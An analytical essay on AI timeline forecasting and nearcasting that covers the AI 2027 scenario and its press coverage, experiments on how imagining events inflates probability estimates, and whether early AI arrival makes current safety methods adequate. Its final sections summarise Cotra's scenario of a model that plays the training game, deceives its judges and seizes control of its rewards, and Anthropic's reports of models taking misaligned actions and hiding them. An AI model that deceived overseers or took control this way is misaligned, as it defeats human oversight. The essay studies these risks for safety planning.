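One defender compared the choice to planning a project. A person might expect a project to take six months but, if asked to go through it step by step, describe only four months of work. The other two months allow for delays, only some of which the person expects. A story also goes through events step by step, so its natural date is earlier than the date its author would plan around.

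This comparison explains why the story is early, but it also shows why its date should not be read as a normal estimate. An author can choose the most likely outcome at every step and still end up with an unlikely story. Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of taking three months and a 20% chance of taking nine. Choosing the most likely outcome at every step gives a story lasting 30 months, but the chance that all ten steps take three months is only 11%, and both the median and the most likely total are 42 months.

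Kokotajlo partly guarded against this by checking the year against his overall timeline. But Lifland admitted to AXRP that the story probably contained too few extraordinary events. If such an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, leaving it out is the best guess for any single month, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Some surprises would speed AI up, but one critic argued that wars, regulation and other disruptions could slow it down by more than any breakthrough could speed it up. If so, leaving out surprises also makes AI progress in the story too fast.

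### The headlines about a delay

In November 2025, Kokotajlo posted that progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027 and that he now gave a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new forecasting model released at the end of December, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Several newspapers and magazines then reported that the expert who had predicted the end of humanity was pushing back the date.

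The most inaccurate version was an Inc. article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the story, OpenBrain's staff try to align their new superhuman programmer that month. Superintelligence arrives months later, and humanity dies out in only one of the two endings, in 2030. The article was therefore wrong about both what happens in the story and how likely the story's authors thought it was.

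The AI Futures Project responded in January 2026 with a list of errors and the publications that had made them:

| Error | What the authors had said or done | Publications named |
|---|---|---|
| Implying that they were confident of a milestone in 2027 | They had called 2027 something like their mode, with later medians | The Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with a new median or similar figure | They had both kinds of figure for each date, but had not published them all prominently | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
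| Presenting Lifland's figures as Kokotajlo's | The new model's website showed results based on Lifland's estimates by default | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The second and third errors can make a delay look much longer. The medians for AGI give a rough idea of the effect, though the articles did not all use these exact figures:

| Comparison | Apparent delay |
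|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 with his median in January 2026 | About 2.5 years |
| The story's date of 2027 with Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 | About 3.5 years |
| The story's date of 2027 with Lifland's median in January 2026 | About 7.5 years |

Only the first row measures how much one person changed his mind. The second adds the gap that already existed between Kokotajlo's mode and median, and the third also adds his disagreement with Lifland.

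Some articles made a subtler version of the second error, because the figure on the model's website was the result of setting every input to its median, which can differ a lot from the median result. Suppose a project has two stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 36%, so the median for the whole project is six years.

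The journalists were only partly to blame. Both men had moved their medians later, and their own announcement described the new model by how much later its dates were. The project conceded that the right figures were tricky to compare because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The footnote about the mode had been on the website from the start, but a reader who wanted to know how much Kokotajlo had changed his mind also needed his old median, which he had mostly given in posts and interviews.

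Journalists were not wrong to treat AI 2027 as a prediction. VentureBeat called it a forecast in the headline *2027 AGI forecast maps a 24-month sprint to human-level AI*, and the first sentence on the scenario's own website begins "We predict". In their note announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland said it showed what they thought the future would look like, though they added that they were "highly uncertain". The articles that the project complained about misstated how confident the prediction was, when it had humanity dying out, or whose figures they were quoting.

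After the articles appeared, the group changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's estimates, published its modes and medians side by side, and began regular updates, the first of which moved the dates earlier. It had also recently added a paragraph about its uncertainty to AI 2027's foreword. Lifland had earlier said the group hoped to set future scenarios further ahead and explain its timelines better.

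### If 2027 passes without AGI

If 2027 ends and AI has not reached the level AI 2027 describes, a defender could not excuse the error by saying that it was only a scenario, though that defence would work for Magma. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that concrete predictions would make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right". They also offered to bet on their forecasts, and promised at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds enough that they would have written the story substantially differently. They would have had no reason to make these offers if they had only wanted to explore a possibility.

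A better defence is that AI 2027's authors never gave 2027 a high probability. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose a sceptic gave it 5%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome a 75% chance and the sceptic 95%, so the evidence will favour the sceptic by about 1.3 to 1. Had Kokotajlo given early arrival a 90% chance, the ratio would be 9.5 to 1. A missed date should therefore lower people's trust in his forecasts slightly, and much less than the headlines implied. If AGI does arrive in time, the evidence will favour him by 5 to 1.

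Readers can also check predictions other than the arrival date. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The authors thought they had been right about coding automation in early 2026, and roughly right about how far China's best models lagged behind American ones. But they had predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026, and found no sign of this. They had also overestimated the security of leading American companies. Their biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, at least by the survey they had chosen as a measure.

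This is how forecasters should treat a prediction, though the authors were grading their own work. The 70% to 90% range depended on which measures they included and how they combined them, and they dropped some older predictions from the comparison. Kokotajlo then used the result in his forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He was using the story as a forecast that events could partly confirm, so it would be odd for him to call it a mere scenario later.

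The August update also made the group's future forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The group had never agreed whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Its documents implied that they did, but some of the authors had assumed that they did not.

This is a reasonable way to forecast, and they announced it in advance, but it makes the forecasts harder to test. If development slows, someone has to estimate how quickly it would have gone otherwise. Applying the condition to AI 2027 after the fact would also be wrong, because the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published with the scenario, included estimates that took account of geopolitics and the wider economy. If political decisions delay AI beyond 2027, the April 2025 forecasts should count as having missed part of what they were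 meant to predict.

### AI 2040

The group was much clearer about whether its next large scenario was a forecast. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. The group still considers the recommended course plausible enough to aim for.

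News reports mostly repeated this distinction. Axios' *First look* (2026) described AI 2040 as a proposal and AI 2027 as a report predicting dire outcomes. Semafor called the earlier scenario a "gloomy prediction" and said the group now advocated a temporary pause. People closer to the authors made the same point. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) described the plan as a wish list, not another prediction, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduced their interview with Kokotajlo in similar terms. The clear label probably helped, but AI 2040 was also easier to describe correctly because it has the word "plan" in its name and few people would mistake an agreement between two governments to delay superintelligence for something that will happen by default.

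AI 2040 comes closer to a nearcast than AI 2027 does because it asks what people should do, though it assumes much larger political changes than Karnofsky allowed. One reader objected that it seemed to assume political leaders would adopt the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader also thought the American government might well decide to take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out. The objection is similar to the one about Magma's careful managers.

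AI 2040 also depends on a timeline estimate, even though it does not predict that its plan will happen. It argues for acting quickly partly on the grounds that superintelligence could otherwise arrive around 2030. A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would offer little to someone who expected it in 2050 anyway.

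## Whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely

Someone writing a nearcast may spend weeks supposing that transformative AI arrives early, and a reader may do so for an hour. Because accepting a premise is different from believing it, both could do this without changing their estimate of how likely early arrival is, but they might not. In many experiments since the 1970s, people who imagined or explained a hypothetical event afterwards thought it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

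### Imagining and explaining

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes one of the first experiments, by Ross, Lepper and colleagues in 1977. Participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Those who had explained an event thought the patient was more likely to do it, even though they knew the event was invented.

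People who explain an event may find good reasons to expect it, so Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then tended to expect him to win, and likewise for Ford. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, Carroll drew on the idea that imagining an object and seeing it involve similar mental processes.

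The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people do such tasks by temporarily assuming that the hypothesis is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. On his account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true, as writing a nearcast does, is enough to make them more confident in it.

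The effect can be large. In the spring of 1993, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball and gave them 15 minutes to read about the seven teams in one division. One group then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and on average gave them a 69% chance of doing so, compared with 46% in a group that explained nothing. In earlier work that Hirt and Markman reviewed, people who had explained a theory about social behaviour were still more confident in it a week later.

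A shift from 46% to 69% multiplies the odds by about 2.6. If writing a nearcast did the same to a planner's odds of early arrival, an estimate of 15% would become 31%. That is above the 25% break-even threshold that applies when early worlds have three times the leverage of late ones. There is no particular reason to expect an effect of exactly this size, but writing a nearcast could raise the planner's estimate enough to make the nearcast seem justified.

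### What added detail does

A nearcast also contains more detail than a bare statement that AI might arrive soon. Adding a detail cannot make a story more likely, because whenever the longer story happens, the shorter one does too. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people's estimates follow this rule by asking students and professional forecasters about events in the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Some participants saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

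| Participants | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| 115 forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
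| The same forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. In every case, the less probable event received the higher estimate. The forecasters were attending a conference in Istanbul, and most worked as analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. Many had used scenarios in their work, so professional experience did not prevent the error.

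No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, because different people judged the two versions. A forecaster who had never thought of an invasion of Poland might also reasonably have raised their estimate after reading about one. But in that case, the forecasters who saw only the outcome had estimated too low, because they had overlooked a way for it to happen. Similarly, a story about early AI might raise a reader's estimate by pointing out a route they had missed, or only by making a familiar possibility more vivid. The increase alone doesn't show which.

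Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation, and asked them to rank several possible findings by likelihood. Only 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above "is a drug addict". When the description added that he killed the employee to stop them talking to the police, 50% ranked it above drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it is plausible but doesn't immediately come to mind. AI scenarios often include motives of this kind, such as a company's reason for hiding a dangerous system from the public.

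Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the cause and effect are to happen together. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. A reader of Lifland's forecast for Magma could make this mistake by remembering the 75% chance of catastrophe and forgetting that it applies only if Magma's situation arises.

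Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. The late arrival of AI is often an outcome of the second kind, since many disruptions could delay it and each is unlikely on its own. They still thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

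### Ease of recall and neglected alternatives

The most common explanation for the effects of imagining is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples of it, or reasons for it, come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman showed this by asking one group to estimate how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" appear in four pages of a novel, and another to estimate how many seven-letter words have "n" as their sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its sixth letter. An analyst who has just written a nearcast can likewise easily recall many reasons for early arrival.

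Koehler puts more weight on people's failure to consider alternatives. Someone who has assumed a hypothesis is true checks how well the evidence fits it, but may not ask whether the evidence fits another hypothesis equally well.

Hirt and Markman distinguished between these explanations by giving 548 students information about two fictional high-school football teams that were about to play each other. Students who explained a convincing win by one team recalled more facts in its favour and rated it more likely to win. Students who explained both a close win and a convincing win by the same team also recalled a one-sided set of facts, but their predictions were no different from those of students who had explained nothing. Biased memory was therefore not enough to produce biased predictions. Hirt and Markman concluded that explaining a second outcome shows people that the result is less predictable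 than they thought, which leads them to consider other possibilities.

### Whether explaining another outcome removes the effect

The football result suggests a simple remedy, which is to have people explain a second possibility, and Hirt and Markman's other studies support it. In one, 307 students read about two firefighters and judged whether a taste for risk goes with success in the job. The evidence favoured neither answer. Students who explained nothing estimated a correlation of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who explained why risk-takers might do better estimated 0.65, and those who explained why they might do worse estimated −0.17. But the estimates of students who explained any two of the three possible relationships (better, worse or no difference) averaged between 0.26 and 0.33, so the second explanation removed the effect of the first.

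The baseball study found a limit to this remedy:

| What people explained | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win by the Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Almost nobody expected the Marlins, a new team, to win. Explaining how they might finish first made little difference, presumably because it didn't persuade anyone that the Expos had serious rivals. A nearcaster who wants to avoid overestimating the chance of early arrival should therefore write a story of later arrival that they find credible. A token paragraph in which AI progress stops for no clear reason would probably make little difference either.

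AI 2027 has two endings, which share the same arrival date for superhuman AI but differ in what happens afterwards. The football study suggests that imagining even two versions of the same outcome might make people less confident in it. Nobody seems to have tested whether it also makes them less confident in a date.

Even the people who explained nothing may have overestimated the Expos. On average, they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher. If they gave the Phillies at least the same 46% chance as the Expos, at most 8% would have been left for the other five teams. Hirt and Markman did not ask for every team's chance, so their study can't show whether the estimates added up to more than 100%.

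The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working through several scenarios can make political experts think them more likely. According to a summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment* by CXO Advisory, an investment research publisher, open-minded experts usually forecast better than dogmatic ones. But they also risked giving a set of alternatives probabilities that summed to more than one, because they could see how each might happen.

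Suppose an analyst's timeline gives early, middle and late arrival chances of 20%, 30% and 50%. After writing a scenario for each, the analyst finds all three more convincing and raises the chances to 30%, 40% and 55%, which sum to 125%. Dividing each by 1.25 brings the total back to 100% and gives 24%, 32% and 44%. Early arrival is still four percentage points higher than before, though the analyst may have learned nothing that justifies the change. Writing several scenarios is therefore a safer remedy if the analyst also compares the results with an estimate made beforehand.

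Research on intelligence analysts also supports checking that probabilities add up. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports a test of analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts list the possible explanations and compare the evidence for each. The technique did not make them more accurate. With or without it, their estimates changed when the researchers divided a possibility into smaller parts. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they summed correctly, then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

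Another possible remedy is to ask about frequencies, such as 10 cases in 100, instead of probabilities. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many biases disappear when people think in frequencies, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Some of the errors in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments became less common when they made it easier to see that one group of cases included another. But the participants in the word experiment were already estimating frequencies, so asking about frequencies can't be a complete remedy. It is also harder to use for transformative AI, because there is no set of similar worlds to count.

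### Experiments with material about AI

No one seems to have randomly assigned people to read or write an AI nearcast and then asked them how likely advanced AI was to arrive early. Several recent studies come close, and their results are mixed.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings. One came from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes very rapid AI progress in the near future. Another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field found no significant change in their views after any of the readings.

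This is the best evidence that experts can read a near-future scenario without changing their minds, but it is weak. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison between two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is a very large effect for a reading that took less than five minutes. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but Field could still have missed a moderate effect. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about is also only a rough measure of someone's timeline.

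In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), one group of 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The data on the first change fit a real change about 147,000 times better than no change. But a combined measure of whether they thought AI would replace human work showed little or no change. Two of the questions in that measure were close to timeline questions, asking whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and the results for each were inconclusive. A text can therefore change how people feel about AI without clearly changing their views about when it will reach a given level.

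Simply giving people an early date may have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* summarises a survey experiment from March 2024 in which three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. People told that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, described Americans' beliefs about the risk of automation as stubborn. Readers can presumably dismiss a date in a short passage more easily than one they have spent an hour imagining.

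A live event moved people more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at Harvard who heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The talk was followed by a conversation that included counterarguments. On average, the audience's estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people already knew:

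| Familiarity with the topic | People | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | −4 |

The remaining person had never heard of the topic. The survey had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker also presented arguments, so people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers. Still, the pattern matches the baseball study, in which people who knew more about baseball were less affected by explaining an Expos win.

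Imagining an event may also make the risk feel closer without making it seem more probable. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 1,007 and 894 people, some of whom worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives. The stories were about long waits for a specialist doctor after cuts to science funding, or a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The effect on policy attitudes varied much more, at 0.16 and 0.54. Neither of the two main measures was an estimate of probability. Readers of a nearcast might likewise find early arrival easier to picture and more urgent without thinking it more likely.

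Imagining a danger can also make people expect a response to it. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment with 42 people from an online group interested in AI. About half first imagined being the US president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. They then tended to give higher chances of cooperation between the two countries than the rest did. The sample is far too small for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a scenario can change estimates of events other than the one it describes.

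### How far the results apply to nearcasts

The laboratory studies probably overstate the effect on experienced analysts in some ways. Most participants were students who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar question and had no earlier estimate to compare with their answer. By contrast, Karnofsky had published his timeline a year before he proposed nearcasting, and most people who write about AI strategy have already considered several arrival dates. But the Istanbul forecasters were also professionals, and people who write nearcasts spend far longer on a scenario than any participant in these experiments. Lifland has said that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument, which is a reason both to write one and to worry about its effect on judgement.

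While the group was writing AI 2027, Lifland's median date moved much earlier, but Kokotajlo's moved slightly later. Both were also following new AI models and working on forecasts then, so nobody can tell how much the writing contributed to either change.

Nearcasting also differs from the experiments, in which most participants explained an outcome and then estimated its probability. A nearcaster assumes that transformative AI will arrive soon and explains what would follow. If Koehler is right, that assumption is enough to make early arrival seem more likely. But the effect might fall mainly on the events the nearcaster explains, such as Magma's failure to detect a deceptive system. Nearcasting would then distort estimates of the danger more than estimates of the arrival date.

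Readers new to the subject are probably at greater risk than authors of thinking a scenario more likely because they have imagined it. They know less and are less likely to have a credible alternative in mind. They are also less likely to have written down an estimate beforehand, so they may not notice that their view has changed.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would measure people's timelines before and after they read a nearcast, and would separate the effect of imagining from the effect of learning something new. Participants would first divide 100% among several periods in which transformative AI might arrive, including "never". A few weeks later, the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of six groups:

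| Group | Task | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read an unrelated story | How much estimates change anyway |
| B | Read a list of the facts and arguments in the nearcast | The effect of new information |
| C | Read the nearcast, labelled as a planning assumption | The effect of the story, by comparison with B |
| D | Read the same text, labelled as a forecast | Whether the label makes a difference |
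| E | Read the same story set in 2045 | Whether the date matters |
| F | Read the nearcast, then write a credible story of later arrival | Whether the remedy works |

Everyone would then give their timeline again, once immediately and once after a month. If estimates of early arrival rose more in C than in B, imagining the story would have had an effect beyond that of the information in it. If they rose equally in C and D, the label would have done nothing to stop readers from treating the assumption as a prediction. The researchers should also ask participants how likely a catastrophe would be if AI arrived early, to find out whether the story changes that estimate instead.

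The wording would have to be identical for every group, because differences in wording could easily hide an effect of imagination. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that framing can shift AI timeline estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* mentions an even larger effect, in which the wording of a question about human extinction changed the answers by a factor of 750,000.

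The experiment would be affordable with ordinary readers. If estimates of early arrival have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes about 256 people in each. Adjusting for people's earlier answers could reduce this to about 90 per group, or 550 in total, if earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. Finding 550 people who work on AI strategy would be much harder, so a study of experts might have to keep only groups B and C.

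Researchers need to test writers of nearcasts separately from readers, because writing a nearcast takes much more effort than reading one. They could ask analysts to record their timelines, then randomly assign half to spend a week planning for AI that arrives in two years and the other half to spend it planning for AI that arrives in twenty. If the two groups' timelines then moved apart, the planning assumption would have changed what the analysts believed.

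## Whether early arrival would make current safety methods more or less adequate

Most of a nearcast's advice concerns safety methods that already exist or that a company could put together within months. To be adequate, those methods must be both relevant and sufficient. They are relevant if companies build transformative AI in roughly the way they build AI now, so that the methods apply to it. They are sufficient if, where they apply, they work well enough to prevent a catastrophe. Methods can be relevant but insufficient, just as a flu vaccine can match the circulating strain and still protect only a minority of the people who receive it.

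Early arrival makes current safety methods more likely to be relevant, since companies have less time to change how they build AI. But it may make them less likely to be sufficient, since researchers have less time to find and fix the methods' flaws. An analyst who assumes transformative AI will come from current training methods has assumed only that current safety methods will be relevant, and can still think they will probably fail.

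### An example with numbers

The probabilities in this table are invented. Success means avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build the AI with current methods | 90% | 50% |
| Success in that case | 40% | 60% |
| Companies build the AI some other way | 10% | 50% |
| Success in that case | 10% | 50% |
| Overall chance of success | 37% | 55% |

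The overall figures come from weighting each chance of success by how likely its case is:

Early: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37

Late: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

In the late world, researchers have had extra years to improve today's safety methods, so these work more often. They have also had time to develop methods for new kinds of AI. In the early world, a new kind of AI would take them by surprise, so the chance of success there is only 10%.

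Current methods account for 36 of the 37 percentage points of success in the early world and 30 of the 55 in the late one. A nearcaster who accepted these numbers would write almost entirely about current methods. A reader might mistake this focus for confidence in those methods, although the nearcaster expects them to fail more often than they work.

With the same numbers, making current safety methods 10 points more likely to suffice adds 9 points to the overall chance of success in the early world and 5 in the late one. If the improvement is equally hard to achieve in both worlds, early arrival has a leverage of 1.8 for this kind of work, and the break-even probability is about 36%. For research on how to align quite different kinds of AI, a 10-point improvement adds 1 point in the early world and 5 in the late one, so the leverage is only 0.2.

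Either of two changes would make the early world at least as safe as the late one. The extra years of research might not make current methods any more reliable, so that they would suffice 60% of the time in both worlds. Or other kinds of AI might be so hard to align that the chance of success with them in the late world would be 14% or less. People who disagree about whether early arrival is more dangerous therefore need to discuss how much the extra time would help and how safe those other kinds of AI would be.

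### The argument that today's AI is unusually safe

MacAskill and Taylor suggested in Forethought's note on timelines that the current paradigm "might be unusually safe". They reasoned, much as Karnofsky did in his reply to Yudkowsky, that models trained on human writing already understand human values, so it is easier to train them to act on those values. An AI that learned from scratch to win strategy games like StarCraft would lack that understanding, and teaching it human goals looks much harder. If superintelligence comes soon, it will probably come from models trained on human text, which is a reason to think that early arrival is safer.

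This argument is plausible for the start of training, but understanding what people want also helps a model deceive them. Alex, the model in the Magma scenario, also begins by learning to predict human data, and its knowledge of human psychology later allows it to manipulate its judges. The advantage may also shrink as training methods change. If most of a model's training became reinforcement learning with automatic scores, the model might become more like the StarCraft player, even though companies would still call the approach by the same name.

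MacAskill and Taylor thought the overall risk of takeover was quite likely lower on longer timelines. One reason was that early arrival probably goes with a faster takeoff. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Improving software works fastest, and companies will probably automate it first. Early arrival would also be a sign that AI is fairly easy to improve, in which case further improvements should come quickly too.

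A fast takeoff is a particular problem for current safety methods because many of them use weaker, trusted models to control stronger ones. The trusted models can score the stronger model's work, monitor its actions, strengthen important computer systems against attack and help with alignment research. These uses become less effective if each new model is far more capable than the last.

Karnofsky discussed a possible answer in 2022. Even if a company suddenly discovers how to build vastly superhuman AI, it can probably run the same algorithm with much less computing power and get a system only slightly more capable than its supervisors. It can then use that system to supervise the next one. He found this plausible and didn't know of a good counterargument. But the company would have to choose a weaker system than it could have, and in a close race it might not.

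The other reasons for pessimism are that early arrival leaves less time for research and for governments to act. Arrival in 2035 or 2045 would allow 8 to 18 more years of progress in computer security, mathematics and other fields than arrival in 2027, perhaps with help from AI. In MacAskill and Taylor's 2027 scenario, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research, and there are no binding international agreements about transformative AI.

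They nevertheless thought detailed plans for using techniques that are ready now would be most valuable on short timelines, mainly because a company with little time has to use the techniques it has, however unreliable.

### Cotra's argument that current methods lead to takeover

Cotra's 2022 analysis is the clearest example of a nearcast that assumes current methods would be relevant but argues that they would not be sufficient. Cotra assumed that a hypothetical company, Magma, would produce transformative AI with its training method, and asked what would happen if Magma tested its model, Alex, much as companies already tested their products.

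When Magma's researchers noticed bad behaviour, they would change the training data or the scoring so that the behaviour earned less reward. They would then retrain Alex and test it on examples it hadn't seen. Cotra expected this to work on any problem that people could recognise and test for, such as prejudiced remarks or deleting a customer's code. Eventually Alex would pass every safety test Magma could devise. It would then be safe enough to sell, and Cotra worried that a responsible company might reasonably think its work was done.

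Alex could pass those tests by being honest and obedient, or by what Cotra called "playing the training game", doing whatever looks best to the people who give the rewards. The two lead to different behavior whenever those people are wrong. Cotra imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding this than by reporting it. She thought it would be very surprising if modern trainers had no similar mistaken beliefs.

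Better supervision would not necessarily solve this. Alex would get more reward by learning what persuaded the judges if Magma hired more thoughtful ones, or by estimating whether it was in a trap if Magma set them. To remove the incentive entirely, Magma would have to eliminate every training situation in which Alex could see that deception would increase its reward. Even then, honesty would only get the same reward as playing the training game, so training might still produce either.

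The damage would be limited while people could check Alex's work. After deployment, hundreds of thousands of copies would do research much faster than people could follow. Magma would have to base rewards on crude signs of success, such as rising profits. It could never give Alex the maximum reward all the time, because training works only if better results earn more. Once the copies were capable enough, taking control of the rewards would be the surest way to maximise them. Cotra thought most other goals would also give Alex a reason to take control, because control would bring security and resources.

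One objection is that training might naturally favour honest systems, perhaps because honesty is a simpler strategy. Cotra considered several versions of this and found none convincing. She thought it dangerous to rely on training being powerful enough to produce transformative AI but too weak to find a strategy that reliably earned more reward. Her argument is a good reason not to depend on the objection, but it doesn't refute it. She accepted that training might fall short of the best strategy in many strange ways that nobody could predict.

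Cotra thought that the sooner transformative AI arrived, the more likely companies were to build it in roughly the way she described. She found the early scenario much scarier than her main expectation, because researchers would have less time to develop safer training techniques or to experiment on weaker models. In her analysis, as in the invented example, early arrival therefore made current safety methods more relevant but less sufficient.

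Some machine learning researchers she had spoken to considered the scenario much more likely than she did, but the risk of AI seeking power much smaller. People who expect current methods to produce transformative AI may also tend to expect those methods to be safe, even though the first belief doesn't imply the second.

Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that if today's development methods led directly to powerful enough AI, disaster was likely unless people took specific countermeasures. His more hopeful judgement about Magma depends on those countermeasures and on the company's other advantages. Both writers thus used nearcasts to warn that the usual methods were not enough.

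### How Anthropic's own assessment has changed

AI companies now sell models that work on computers for hours with little supervision, so there is evidence about how current safety methods perform on systems somewhat like Alex. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes assessments of the risk that its own models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment.

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases tried to hide their actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models raised the assessment again in September. The November entry below comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who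 tentatively agreed with it in his review of that release, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Models | Assessed risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low |

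A low risk from present models does not show that the same methods would suffice for transformative AI. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts from the claim that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to carry out harmful plans unnoticed. Transformative AI might well have them, and that part of the argument would then fail. The report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

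The report also concludes that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones. It rates such misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these lines and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Several moderately strong lines can support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they support it much less if they share a weakness, such as models being able to recognise the tests behind more than one of them.

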